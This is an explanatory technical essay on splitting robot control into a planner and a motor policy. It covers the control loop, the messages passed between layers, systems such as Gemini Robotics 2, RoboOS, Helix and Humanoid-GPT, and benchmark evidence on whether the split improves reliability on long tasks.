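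Many later sources put the VLA in the cerebellum instead. *RoboOS* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cerebellum skill library" that contains VLAs along with programs for grasping and navigation. According to ijiwei, Beijing's city plan of February 2025 lists "cerebellum" skill models and motion control as separate goals. But in June 2026, Leiphone's *超越 SONIC ！人形机器人通用小脑迎来 GPT 时刻* used "general cerebellum" for a model that only keeps a humanoid balanced while it copies a motion.

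| Source | "Brain" | "Cerebellum" |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry guidance, 2023 | Large AI models, including end-to-end ones | Motion control and whole-body coordination |
| Tan and colleagues, 2025 | A planner for one or more robots | A library of skills, including VLAs |
| Leiphone, 2026 | Not the article's subject | A whole-body controller |

Differences between robots may explain some of this. An arm bolted to a table doesn't need to balance, so a VLA can be its lowest learned layer. A humanoid may need another layer below the VLA, and that layer then seems to fit the name "cerebellum" better.

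"Brain" is a loose term too. Global Times' *China unveils 'super brain' enabling robots to autonomously carry out long-horizon tasks* (2026) uses it for a complete system that understands a task, selects skills and carries them out. The article describes a video of a humanoid completing three subtasks from one instruction, but gives no success rate.

The comparison with biology is loose. The cerebellum is part of the brain, and it mainly adjusts the timing and coordination of movements that other areas start. People with a damaged cerebellum can usually still move, though clumsily, whereas a robot without its motor policy can't do the task at all. The terms "System 1" and "System 2" come from psychology, where they describe fast and slow thinking, and they fit robots no better. A layered robot's resemblance to the human brain is therefore not evidence that it will be more reliable.

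### The control loop

Most layered systems repeat some version of these steps:

1. Observe. The robot takes new camera images. Some systems also turn them into text, such as a description of where each object is.
2. Update memory. The system adds what has happened since the last decision and may discard or summarize older information.
3. Choose a subtask. The planner uses the images, the memory and the overall goal to produce an instruction.
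4. Move. The motor policy produces one action chunk after another under that instruction until it reaches the termination condition.
5. Check. The system judges whether the subtask is complete.
6. Continue, retry or replan. If the subtask is partly done, the robot carries on. If the attempt failed, the planner can repeat the instruction or choose a different one. If it succeeded, the planner moves on.

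The loop that Hu and colleagues describe returns to its first step, and the planner takes the result into account when it chooses its next instruction. The loop has no separate steps for checking and replanning.

The two models together form a single policy:

π(a | h, g) = Σ_ℓ π_motor(a | o, ℓ) π_plan(ℓ | m, g)

Here h is everything the robot has observed, g is the overall goal, o is the current observation, m is what the memory keeps from h, and ℓ is a possible subtask instruction. The sum covers every instruction the planner might give, each weighted by its probability.

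Suppose the cupboard is open and the soup is still on the counter. The planner has a 90% chance of choosing "put the soup in the cupboard" and a 10% chance of choosing "close the cupboard". The motor policy reaches for the can 95% of the time under the first instruction and 5% of the time under the second. The robot will then reach for the can with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The formula also shows why a layered system needs a steerable motor policy. If the motor policy's output does not depend on ℓ, π_motor(a | o, ℓ) reduces to π_motor(a | o) and can move outside the sum. The planner's probabilities, which are all that is left inside, add up to 1, so the planner has no effect. In this version, the motor policy receives only ℓ and the current observation, so the robot's memory can influence its movements only through ℓ.

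The formula describes a single action just after the planner has chosen an instruction. The planner doesn't choose again for every chunk, so the robot follows the same instruction for several seconds. This keeps it from switching back and forth between the can and the door. But if the planner chooses the wrong instruction, the robot keeps following it until the termination condition ends the attempt.

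### When should the planner take over again?

The simplest termination condition is a timer. Hu and colleagues recommend 4 to 8 seconds as a compromise between correcting errors quickly and running the planner less often. With a six-second timer, a fifteen-minute job needs 150 planner decisions, and a motor policy that runs twice a second completes 12 cycles per decision. A timer often goes off in the middle of a subtask, so the planner has to recognize that the subtask is unfinished and repeat the instruction.

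A success detector can instead return control to the planner when the subtask is complete. It still needs a time limit, or a robot that has dropped the soup might keep trying to place it indefinitely. The planner can also estimate how long each subtask will take, but it can't easily predict a missed grasp.

The planner takes time to run too. If each decision takes two seconds and the robot stands still while it waits, 150 decisions add five minutes to the job. Some systems avoid this delay by running the planner while the robot moves. The planner's choice is then based on slightly old images, which could be a problem if the can falls over in the meantime.

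### The kitchen counter, step by step

Suppose the goal is "put the groceries away, then wash up", and the system has a success detector and a time limit. The planner receives images of a closed cupboard, a bag of rice, a can of soup and a dirty plate. The memory is empty, and the planner chooses "open the cupboard". The motor policy pulls the handle, the detector confirms that the door is open, and the memory records it.

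The next instruction is "put the rice in the cupboard". The bag slips and lands on its side on the counter, and the time limit runs out. The memory records a failed attempt. The planner can repeat the instruction, or replan with "stand the bag upright" if the motor policy can't pick up a bag lying on its side.

After the rice and soup are in, the robot pushes the door, but the door swings open again. The detector compares the images with the instruction and finds the subtask incomplete, so the robot retries.

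Instructions for washing the plate need more careful wording. After the robot has washed the front, the planner can infer from its memory that the back comes next, but a motor policy without memory may be unable to identify which side is the back. The planner can instead issue "turn the plate over" and then "scrub the side facing up", which the policy can follow from the current image. The planner can then choose "put the plate in the rack". The memory now records both sides as clean, so it gives the planner no cue to send the robot back to the first side.

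The system could still fail if the detector classified a nearly closed door as closed, or if the planner gave an instruction too vague for the motor policy. But a person could read the record of instructions and checks to find where the run went wrong.

### What passes between the layers

Planners don't have to communicate in sentences. The same step could take any of these forms:

| Type of message | Example in the counter task |
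|---|---|
| Text | "Put the soup in the cupboard" |
| Image points or traces | A dot on the can and a line from it to the shelf |
| Learned vector | A list of numbers whose meaning the two models learned together |
| Tool call | A command to run the grasping program on the can |

Text instructions are the easiest for the planner to send with existing models, since VLMs produce text and VLAs accept it. People can also read and correct them. But text is imprecise about positions, and the motor policy may not respond correctly to wording that differs from its training data. In the AgentMem experiments, adding memory helped far more when the planner could both describe the target and point to it.

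Points and traces are better at showing where to move. The planner in HAMSTER, a system from 2025, draws a rough path for the gripper on the camera image, and a separate motor policy follows it. The 2D path doesn't fully specify depth or grip force, so the motor policy has to supply them. The path may also go out of date if an object moves.

A learned vector can encode details that are hard to express in words or marks. Training can adjust both models so that the planner's vector contains the information that most helps the motor policy. But people can't simply read the vector to see whether the planner selected the wrong object or the motor policy responded to it incorrectly. Replacing the planner also usually requires more training.

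With tool calls, the planner names a function and supplies its inputs. The function could be a navigation program, a web search or a VLA that takes a text instruction, so a tool call can contain the other kinds of message. The function can also return a result, such as "no egg found". But engineers have to set up the tools, and the planner can't use a skill that no tool provides.

### Gemini Robotics 2: a planner with interchangeable tools

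Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. It consists of a VLA that controls the robot, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware, and Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls ER 2 the robot's "high-level brain". ER 2 breaks a request into steps, uses the VLA to carry them out and tracks progress until the task is done. Google says ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

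The VLA controls walking as well as the arms and hands. In Parada's example, someone asks the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. One instruction covers both walking and handling the can, which some other systems would treat as separate subtasks.

ER 2 communicates through tool calls. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers register a VLA or a robot's navigation functions as tools and stream video to the model. ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, and it decides when to switch to that step using its estimate of progress, which is still often wrong. In one demonstration, ER 2 has Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fetch a snack. To do this, ER 2 calls Spot's own movement and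 arm functions.

Google tested ER 2 with three ways of carrying out its instructions: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person steering a robot by remote control. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three. The test with a person is useful because fewer failures should come from clumsy movements, which makes differences in planning easier to see.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, accepts text, images, video and audio, and outputs only text. Its context window holds up to 128,000 tokens. If each image took 256 tokens, as in π0.5, the window would hold about 500 images, or two minutes of video from four cameras at one frame per second. ER 2 may use fewer tokens per image, but it would probably still need to summarize or discard some of the video from a fifteen-minute job. Google tells users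 not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

### RoboOS: one brain for several robots

RoboOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, applies the brain-and-cerebellum architecture to groups of robots. Its planner, RoboBrain, runs in the cloud, and each robot has its own skill library. A shared memory stores a map of rooms and objects, a history of tasks and tool calls, and the state of each robot, including its battery level.

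RoboBrain first turns a request into a graph of subtasks that shows which ones must wait for others. The counter task would have two chains of four subtasks, one for the groceries and one for the plate. Two robots could work on both chains at once and finish in half the time if every subtask took equally long. The graph also records that the cupboard door must be open before either the rice or the soup goes in.

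A separate software agent manages each subtask and chooses tools for it. Tan and colleagues give the example of finding an egg and putting it on the table. If the robot detects no egg in the kitchen, the agent uses the shared map to infer that the egg might be in the fridge, then calls the navigation tool to send the robot there. RoboBrain can add image-based guidance to these tool calls by sending the region of an object to grasp and a path for the movement.

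The team trained the planner from Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. The planner scored 81.7% on tests of multi-robot planning, compared with 53.6% for the original model and 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which is about a hundred times as large. The team had used DeepSeek-V3 to generate 45,000 training examples set in restaurants, homes and supermarkets, the same three settings as the test. Much of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with such examples. The scores measure only the plans, not how well robots carried them out.

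Tan and colleagues report an average response time of less than a millisecond between the robots and the cloud. That figure presumably covers only sending messages, since a model of this size takes much longer to write a plan. A later version, *RoboOS-NeXT* (2025), keeps the brain-cerebellum division and combines information about places, events and robots in a single memory.

### Helix: layers that run at different speeds

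The company Figure built Helix for its humanoid robots in 2025 and added a third layer in Helix 02 the following year. The numbers below come from Figure's *Helix* and *Introducing Helix 02*.

| Layer | Helix | Helix 02 |
|---|---|---|
| System 2, for language and scenes | 7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 updates a second | No rate given |
| System 1, for movement | 80 million parameters, 200 commands a second for the upper body | 200 commands a second for the whole body |
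| System 0, for balance and coordination | None | 10 million parameters, 1,000 commands a second |

In the original Helix, System 2 reduces the camera images, the robot's state and a spoken or written instruction to one learned vector. System 1 combines the latest vector with newer images and produces about 25 movement commands for each new vector. The two run on separate graphics chips, so System 1 never has to wait for System 2. Figure trained System 1 with about the same delay between vector and images as it would have on the robot, so that it would learn to work with out-of-date vectors.

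Figure trained both systems together, using errors in the movements to correct System 2 as well as System 1. The original System 2 mostly interpreted short commands from people, such as "pick up the ketchup". It updated its vector about eight times a second, whereas a planner might choose a new subtask only every few seconds. The original Helix is therefore closer to GR00T N1, which counts here as a single VLA, than to a planner with a separate motor policy.

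Helix also predicts what percentage of its current task is complete, which helps engineers chain behaviors together. Hu and colleagues list Helix as a system with a fixed timer. Both descriptions could be right, because System 2 can refresh its vector at regular intervals while the percentage indicates when to start the next behavior.

Helix 02 is closer to a full layered system. System 2 now sequences behaviors, with commands such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it", and System 1 turns System 2's vectors into target positions for every joint. System 0 adjusts the joints so that the robot follows those targets without falling over. Figure trained System 0 in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

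In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes. It performs 61 actions without help, at one point closing a drawer with its hip because its hands are full. Figure doesn't report how often the robot succeeds, and even a robot that usually fails could produce one successful video given enough attempts. A robot with a 99% chance of completing each action would finish all 61 about 54% of the time, and one with a 95% chance would finish about 4% of the time.

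### Humanoid-GPT: the narrower kind of cerebellum

Humanoid-GPT, which Leiphone calls a general cerebellum, does roughly the job of System 0. It receives the robot's joint positions and movements along with a target pose, and outputs commands for the 29 joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid. It has no camera or language input, so it can't identify a cupboard or follow an instruction to open one.

In *Humanoid-GPT*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of human motion and converted them to the robot's joints. They added sped-up and slowed-down copies, which brought the dataset to 2 billion frames, about five times its original size. They divided the motions into about 300 groups and trained a separate expert controller for each by reinforcement learning in simulation. They then trained a single network to imitate all the experts, using situations the network itself had reached and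 the corrections the experts would have made there. This gives the network practice at recovering from its own errors, which many VLAs lack.

The largest version, with 80 million parameters, followed 92.6% of unfamiliar motions in simulation without falling. Leiphone contrasts this with 76.9% for a simple three-layer network, but that network trained on only 2 million frames. The smallest Humanoid-GPT scored 83.3% with the same amount of data. A large convolutional network, a more traditional design, reached 89.1% with all 2 billion frames. The new design therefore seems to account for only part of the 16-point gap, and much of the rest seems to come from more data and larger networks. Humanoid-GPT still followed motions more closely than the convolutional network, with an average position error of 41 millimeters compared with 56.

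Qi and colleagues also tested a medium-sized version on a real G1 with four dances that weren't in its training data. The robot's joints were off by an average of 5 to 6 degrees, slightly less than with three other controllers. Leiphone says the model beat a controller called SONIC in real-robot tests, but the paper's comparison of these dances doesn't include SONIC. Qi and colleagues' controller responds in under 1.5 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, fast enough to correct a robot's balance many times a second.

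"Success" here means staying upright while following the motion, so a humanoid could succeed and still put the soup on the wrong shelf. Another model would have to look at the room and generate the target poses. Qi and colleagues leave combining Humanoid-GPT with a planner or a VLA to future work. They removed recordings of people climbing stairs or sitting on chairs from the training data because their simulation contained only flat, empty ground.

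## What are the arguments for and against separating planning from movement?

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several robotics companies have put a planner above a VLA, while Tesla and X2Robot, among others, train one network for the whole job. The usual arguments for separation concern speed, training data, reuse, inspection and recovery from mistakes. All five have some merit, but some support only adding a fast controller or a success detector, not a separate planner.

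### Speed

A humanoid that starts to tip over has to correct its balance within a fraction of a second, and a gripper that hits something hard should reduce its force about as quickly. Large models can't respond that fast. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives typical delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for large VLAs, and a planner that reasons in text before answering can take much longer. In a layered system, the planner can run slowly while a smaller network keeps the robot moving.

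Separating planning from movement doesn't guarantee speed, though. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a layered system from π0.5 in which the planner lists waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper state and a duration. When the planner generated these one token at a time, a plan of seven waypoints took 57 passes through the network in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, each plan took 1,094 milliseconds, longer than the movement it produced, and the arms moved only 29% of the time. Generating a whole waypoint in each pass cut the delay to 125 milliseconds, and the arms then moved 66% of the time, but success rates on three real tasks stayed about the same.

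Single VLAs can also hide their delays by computing the next action chunk while the robot carries out the current one, as π0.7 does. This is called asynchronous execution. If the new chunk doesn't match the movement under way, the arm jerks. Real-time chunking avoids this by fixing the commands that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, then generating the rest to continue smoothly from them. With a delay of 100 milliseconds at 50 commands a second, it fixes the first five commands. *React When You Need To* (2026) explains that this method adds computation at run time, which a later version avoids by simulating delays during training.

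Neither method lets a robot react instantly. *FutureRTC* (2026) points out that the images used to generate each chunk of actions are already out of date when the robot carries it out. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) adds that generating actions faster isn't enough to make a robot more responsive.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroVLA*, designed a controller for quick reactions and took the brain analogy further than most. A "cortical" VLM turns the images and instruction into a compact code for the task. A "cerebellar" network adjusts that code using recent joint positions and contact forces, and a "spinal" network of simulated spiking neurons turns the result into movement. The adjustment is

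z′ = (1 + γ)(g·z) + β

where z is the code from the VLM and g controls how much of it gets through. The values γ and β depend on the robot's recent physical state. After a collision, γ can move close to −1, which cancels the forward movement, while β adds a movement backward.

When this robot hit an unexpected obstacle, it began to withdraw in under 50 milliseconds, whereas a response that went through the VLM would take over 200. It recovered in 54.8% of collision trials, while the four VLAs in the comparison never recovered. The cerebellar network also reduced jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, by 75.6%.

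These results are good evidence for fast force feedback but weak evidence for separating planning from movement. A robot that needs quick reflexes needs a fast controller whether or not it also has a planner. Guo and colleagues trained the whole system end to end, and its VLM never issues subtasks. The other models relied mainly on vision, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of the layers from that of the force sensor. Guo and colleagues also say that their modules don't correspond one-to-one with parts of the brain, and that a 54.8% recovery rate doesn't guarantee safety.

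### Training data

Many web pages explain how to clean a kitchen, but few record the joint angles and grip forces involved. A layered system can train the planner on web data and the motor policy on robot data. The planner also keeps its general knowledge, because it doesn't go through the robot training that makes many VLMs forget.

A planner can also learn from videos of people. *GHOST* (2026) describes a layered system whose high-level policy trains on human demonstrations as well as robot data. The paper also includes a version trained on robot data alone, to separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of the human data. Without such a control, researchers could attribute an improvement to the hierarchy when it came from the extra data.

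A single model can learn from both sources too, as π0.5 did, and X2Robot bases its end-to-end model, WALL-OSS, on large-scale multimodal pretraining. But Yu and colleagues found that mixing the data doesn't always stop the VLM from forgetting. A separate planner avoids that problem, but the motor policy still needs well-labeled robot data, because it can't learn from web pages how to turn a planner's instruction like "stand the bag upright" into a movement.

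### Reuse

A planner that issues text could in principle work with any robot that accepts text. Google's ER 2, for example, can direct a VLA on one robot and the built-in functions of another, Spot. Engineers could install a better planner without retraining the motor policy, or keep the planner when they move to a new robot.

This kind of reuse is a central aim of *SaiVLA-0* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its "cerebrum" is a VLM with frozen weights. A smaller "pons" network, named after the part of the brainstem that relays signals to the cerebellum, converts the VLM's features for the "cerebellum" to use. The cerebellum produces actions in chunks of 20 time steps. At each step, it moves each of the robot's 16 controls up or down by a fixed amount or leaves it unchanged. The cerebrum runs once every five chunks. According to Shi and colleagues, a new cerebrum would require retraining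 only the pons, and a new robot would require training only the cerebellum.

The evidence for this is thin, and Shi and colleagues call it preliminary. SaiVLA-0 averaged 99.0% on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, but the cerebrum ran for every chunk, so the result doesn't show how well the slower schedule works. In a related experiment, the team replaced one VLM with another, and average success fell from 92.5% to 90.1%. That experiment used the action head from GR00T N1.5 and retrained it for each VLM, so it doesn't show that SaiVLA-0's own parts are easy to swap. The team had planned full tests on real robots but had not yet run them.

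One result is also hard to explain. Because the VLM is frozen, the team could compute its features once and store them, which cut training time for the GR00T head from 7.5 hours to 4.5. Average success also rose from 86.5% to 92.5%, and Shi and colleagues don't know why, since storing the features should have changed only the speed.

A planner and a motor policy that connect easily may still work badly together. When Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction and used it as the motor policy in a layered system, success fell from 73.3% to 32.0% because the policy had become less responsive to other instructions. Upgrading only the planner didn't clearly help either. A planner eight times as large scored 73.3%, compared with 76.0% for the smaller one, perhaps because the tasks didn't require the extra knowledge.

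A planner may produce sensible plans that the motor policy can't carry out, even if both parts work well on their own. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) calls this a "coupling mismatch". *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026) reduces the mismatch by training the motor policy on subgoals instead of the original task instructions. This is a reasonable solution, but replacing one part may then require retraining the other.

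### Inspection

People can read a planner's instructions as the robot works. If the next instruction is "close the cupboard" but the soup that belongs inside is still on the counter, a person or a program can block it before the robot moves. An end-to-end VLA that outputs only movements produces no instructions to check in advance.

However, a robot's movements may not match its written plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to write out its plan before acting. On familiar tasks the written plans were 100% accurate, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese, an error that a supervisor reading only the plan would have missed.

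Xie and colleagues tested whether their planner's waypoints affected the robot's movements. They replaced each target position with the arm's current position and kept the images, instruction and random noise the same. If the motor policy had relied on the targets, its movements should have changed a lot. The movements changed only 0.6% as much as they did with new random noise, and the robot succeeded about as often as before. The motor policy had learned to do the task from the images and the original instruction, which it also received. After the team redesigned the connection between the planner and the motor policy, erasing the targets lowered success by 7.4 percentage points. With the plan intact, the redesign raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from 91.0% to 96.2%.

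Written reasoning can improve a model's performance without explaining its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which leads to better results, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In a comparison of two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, further training often made the car's planned path more accurate even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

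In all three studies, the part that produced the movement had information besides the text or plan. A motor policy that receives only a subtask and the current images has less information to use in place of the plan, but it can still ignore the subtask if each scene in its training data came with only one instruction.

One remedy is to check the movement against the text plan. Wu and colleagues sampled several possible movements, simulated each one and had a VLM pick the movement whose outcome best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks, but it requires accurate predictions of what each movement will do, which are harder to make in a real kitchen than in a simulator.

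### Recovery

A layered system with a success detector can notice a failed step and try again. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the detector catches a failure with probability d, and the robot gets one retry whenever that happens. The probability of completing a step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p)dp

The first term covers steps that succeed at once. The second covers steps that fail, trigger the detector and succeed on the retry. For p = 0.9 and a task of ten steps:

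| Share of failures detected | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

This is a large improvement for a single retry, but it depends on the assumptions that each attempt is independent of the last, every failure is recoverable, and the detector never raises a false alarm.

Retries can be much less reliable than first attempts, as in the coffee-making experiment. If retries succeeded only 14% of the time, as they did for the plain policy on one step, perfect detection would raise success on the ten-step task from 35% to just 41%. The added network raised that retry rate to 94%, which would bring success on the whole task to about 94% as well. Some failures, such as a broken plate, can't be retried at all. If one failure in five were like this, the 90% in the table would fall to 75%.

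False alarms matter if repeating a finished step can undo it. Let f be the probability that the detector flags a finished step as unfinished, and suppose that a needless repeat goes wrong as often as a first attempt. Then

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(d − f)

so raising f does as much harm as raising d by the same amount does good. GPT-6 Astra's results in *LADDER*'s tests on still images give d = 0.864 and f = 0.289. The ten-step task would then succeed 61% of the time, compared with 80% if the same detector raised no false alarms. The 61% is probably pessimistic, since pushing a closed door again usually does no harm.

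Hu and colleagues added errors to the success detector in their simulated system. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, marking unfinished steps as complete did far more harm than marking finished steps as incomplete, because the planner moved on too early. Errors of the second kind were random, so a later check usually corrected them. The team warns that a real detector may repeat the same mistake many times in a row, which could keep the robot on a finished step for a long time.

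These formulas don't require a separate planner. If an end-to-end VLA drops a bag of rice, its next images show the bag on the counter, and it may reach for the bag again. A success detector could also trigger a retry by the same policy. A planner is most useful when the second attempt should differ from the first, such as when the robot should stand the bag upright before trying to lift it.

### The case for end-to-end training

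Some of the clearest arguments for end-to-end training come from self-driving cars. In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined" and argues that it is easier to learn human values from data than to write them as rules. He has also said that Tesla is adapting its driving model for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

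The interface between the planner and the motor policy can discard information that the motor policy needs. The instruction "Put the plate in the rack" leaves out that the plate is slippery, or that the robot has already dropped it once. The motor policy can recover some of this from its own camera images, but not what happened earlier or out of view. Engineers can pass more information through the interface without merging the two models, as AgentMem does by letting the planner point as well as use words.

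Another objection is that training can't easily correct a planner through a text interface. If L is the error in the robot's movement a, z is the planner's message and θ is the planner's weights, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a)(∂a/∂z)(∂z/∂θ)

When z is a vector of continuous values, training can compute all three terms and adjust the planner to reduce the error. But if z is a sentence, the last term is no use, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the words unchanged. Elluswamy writes that in an end-to-end network "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". *Beyond Flat Policies* instead keeps its planner frozen while the motor policy learns from experience, so this learning can't correct a planner that gives poor instructions.

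Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it can make instructions that led to good results more likely without differentiating through the text. *MATCH* (2026) trains both levels of a navigation system this way, on the same experience. However, reinforcement learning needs many attempts, which are slow and expensive to collect on a real robot.

A layered system can also be trained end to end if its layers exchange vectors, as in NeuroVLA and Figure's original Helix. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit end-to-end VLAs with removing the barriers between modules in *PhysiFlow*, but their own humanoid controller has three parts. They use errors from the lowest part, which tracks the planned motion, to correct the part that generates it. The objection about training therefore applies most strongly to planners that communicate only in text, which are also the easiest for people to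 inspect.

Proponents of end-to-end training also point to speech recognition, which once used separate stages to identify sounds, assemble them into words and form sentences, until single networks trained on the whole job replaced those stages. Mehta and colleagues argue that robots' difficulties with long-horizon planning come partly from a similar lack of integration across perception, action and reasoning. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) also argues for one shared model for planning, acting and monitoring, though it acknowledges that current end-to-end policies are often weak at long-horizon planning.

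Whether robotics will follow the same path depends partly on how much data it can get. *Autonomous Decisions The Bias Variance Tradeoff in Self Driving Technology* relates the choice between a single network and a system of several parts to the bias-variance tradeoff in statistics. A fixed boundary between parts builds in its designers' assumptions, and more training data won't correct any errors in them. But the boundary also leaves less for the system to learn, which helps when data are scarce. Robot data are still scarce compared with text or recorded speech. Elluswamy concedes that modular driving systems "may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning".

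Hu and colleagues accept that a perfect VLA would make a planner almost pointless. They think a more realistic future VLA would carry out short commands very reliably but still struggle with long or indirect ones. To imitate such a model, they wrote a program that could carry out short commands almost perfectly in simulation. With a full planning system above it, the robot completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks, but simplifying the planning system could reduce that rate to nearly zero. However, the program did nothing when it couldn't parse a command, so the experiment assumed a motor policy that depends entirely on clear instructions. A future VLA might cope better with vague instructions.

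## Does the split make robots more reliable?

Adding a planner to a VLA usually raises the share of long tasks a robot completes in tests. The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the same motor policy with and without a planner. Success on their long tasks was 25.3% without a planner, 40.6% with a simple one and 67.1% with their best design. However, the best design used information about the scene that a real robot would lack, and it still failed about a third of the time.

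### One motor policy, three systems

The study used a simulated ALOHA, a research robot with two arms that works at a table. The motor policy was a VLA from Google's Gemini Robotics family, and it ran in three ways:

- Alone. This is end-to-end control.
- With a simple planner. A VLM looks at the camera images and issues a new command at fixed intervals. It answers without reasoning first and has no memory.
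- With the best design. The planner reasons before it answers and reads a text description of the scene. It also has notes from earlier runs of the same task, and a success detector determines when it takes over again.

Each score below averages five tasks with 200 trials each, and each trial had a two-minute limit.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
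| Simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% |
| Best design | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% |

The standard errors are all below 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the larger gaps.

The simple planner made no difference on the short tasks. Each involved moving only one object, such as putting a banana into a bowl, so there was nothing to divide up. Of the five long tasks, four involved moving two objects and one involved moving three, so all were much shorter than the kitchen counter task, which has eight subtasks.

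The instructions in the reasoning tasks describe things indirectly, as in "put the sourest fruit in the bowl", which the planner can reword as "put the lime in the bowl". Three of the five tasks require moving only one object. Much of the gain on these tasks therefore probably comes from rewording the instruction, which a planner could do once at the start. The study does not include a version in which the planner only rewords the instruction at the start.

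On the long tasks, the VLA alone did worse than its success rate per object would predict. If it moved each object successfully 69.6% of the time, and the moves were independent, it would complete about 45% of the long tasks, but it completed 25.3%. The simple planner completed 40.6%, close to that prediction. At 78.2% per object, the best design would complete about 59%, but it completed 67.1%, perhaps because it could retry failed moves. The comparison is rough because some of the long tasks use different objects and all allow less time per object, but it suggests that the simple planner mainly removes the extra difficulty of following a long instruction, while the success rate of each move still largely limits how many long tasks the robot completes.

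The best design scores 42 points higher than the VLA alone on long tasks. The simple planner accounts for 15 of those points and the other design choices for 27.

### Which design choices matter

Hu and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time. In their standard version, the planner is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which issues a command every eight seconds and reasons before each one. It keeps its last three decisions in memory, and its scene description includes which objects are touching. The motor policy has 3 billion parameters.

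| Change to the standard version | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Planner** | | | |
| Flash, no reasoning first | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Flash-Lite (smaller), no reasoning first | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Flash-Lite, reasoning first | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Pro (larger), reasoning first | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| **Motor policy** | | | |
| 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
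| 1 billion, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| **Termination condition** | | | |
| Planner's own time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| **Scene description** | | | |
| None, images only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Description using boxes around objects | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| **Summaries for the planner** | | | |
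| Last step | 74.6% | 52.6% | 72.8% |
| Current run | 71.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| Earlier runs of the same task | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

Letting the planner reason before answering added 5 points on long tasks for Flash and nearly 10 for Flash-Lite. On the reasoning tasks, it added almost 17 points for Flash-Lite but less than 1 for Flash, a difference that could be due to chance. The planner's size mattered less. Flash-Lite did better on long tasks than the much more capable Pro when both reasoned first. Hu and colleagues suggest that a larger planner might be more useful when the robot faces something like an unfamiliar coffee machine.

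The motor policy had the largest effect. Tripling its size raised success on long tasks by 11 points. Fine-tuning the smaller policy on demonstrations from the same simulator should have made the test easier, but success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. The team thinks the fine-tuned policy had become worse at following slightly different wordings of an instruction, which a planner constantly produces.

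The π0.5 fine-tuned on a single instruction had the same problem. It scored 32.0% with a planner, while the unmodified π0.5 scored 43.3% on the same tasks without one. Fine-tuning a motor policy for a particular kitchen could therefore lower performance by more than a planner raises it. The study doesn't report how the fine-tuned policies performed without a planner, so some of the drop may have come from a loss of general skill.

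The success detector beat the eight-second timer by 5 points on long tasks and 8 on reasoning tasks. Asking the planner to estimate how long each command would take worked less well than the timer. However, the detector had an advantage because it could read from the simulator which objects were touching. Its 80.9% score on reasoning tasks also matches the best design's score to two decimal places, with the same error bar, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

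Better scene descriptions helped about as much as adding the simple planner. With images alone, the planner scored 38.8% on long tasks. Adding a description that included contacts between objects raised the score to 52.4%, probably because it made clear whether the gripper was holding an object. A description based only on images slightly lowered the score. Boxes around the objects raised it to 47.9%, which is more useful for real robots because the planner can draw the boxes from camera images. The boxes didn't help with the reasoning tasks.

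Giving the planner more history made almost no difference. Long-task success stayed between 57.8% and 59.9% whether the planner saw one past step or the entire run. Summaries of the current run didn't help either. Everything on the table was in view, unlike in RoboMME, where memory helped a great deal.

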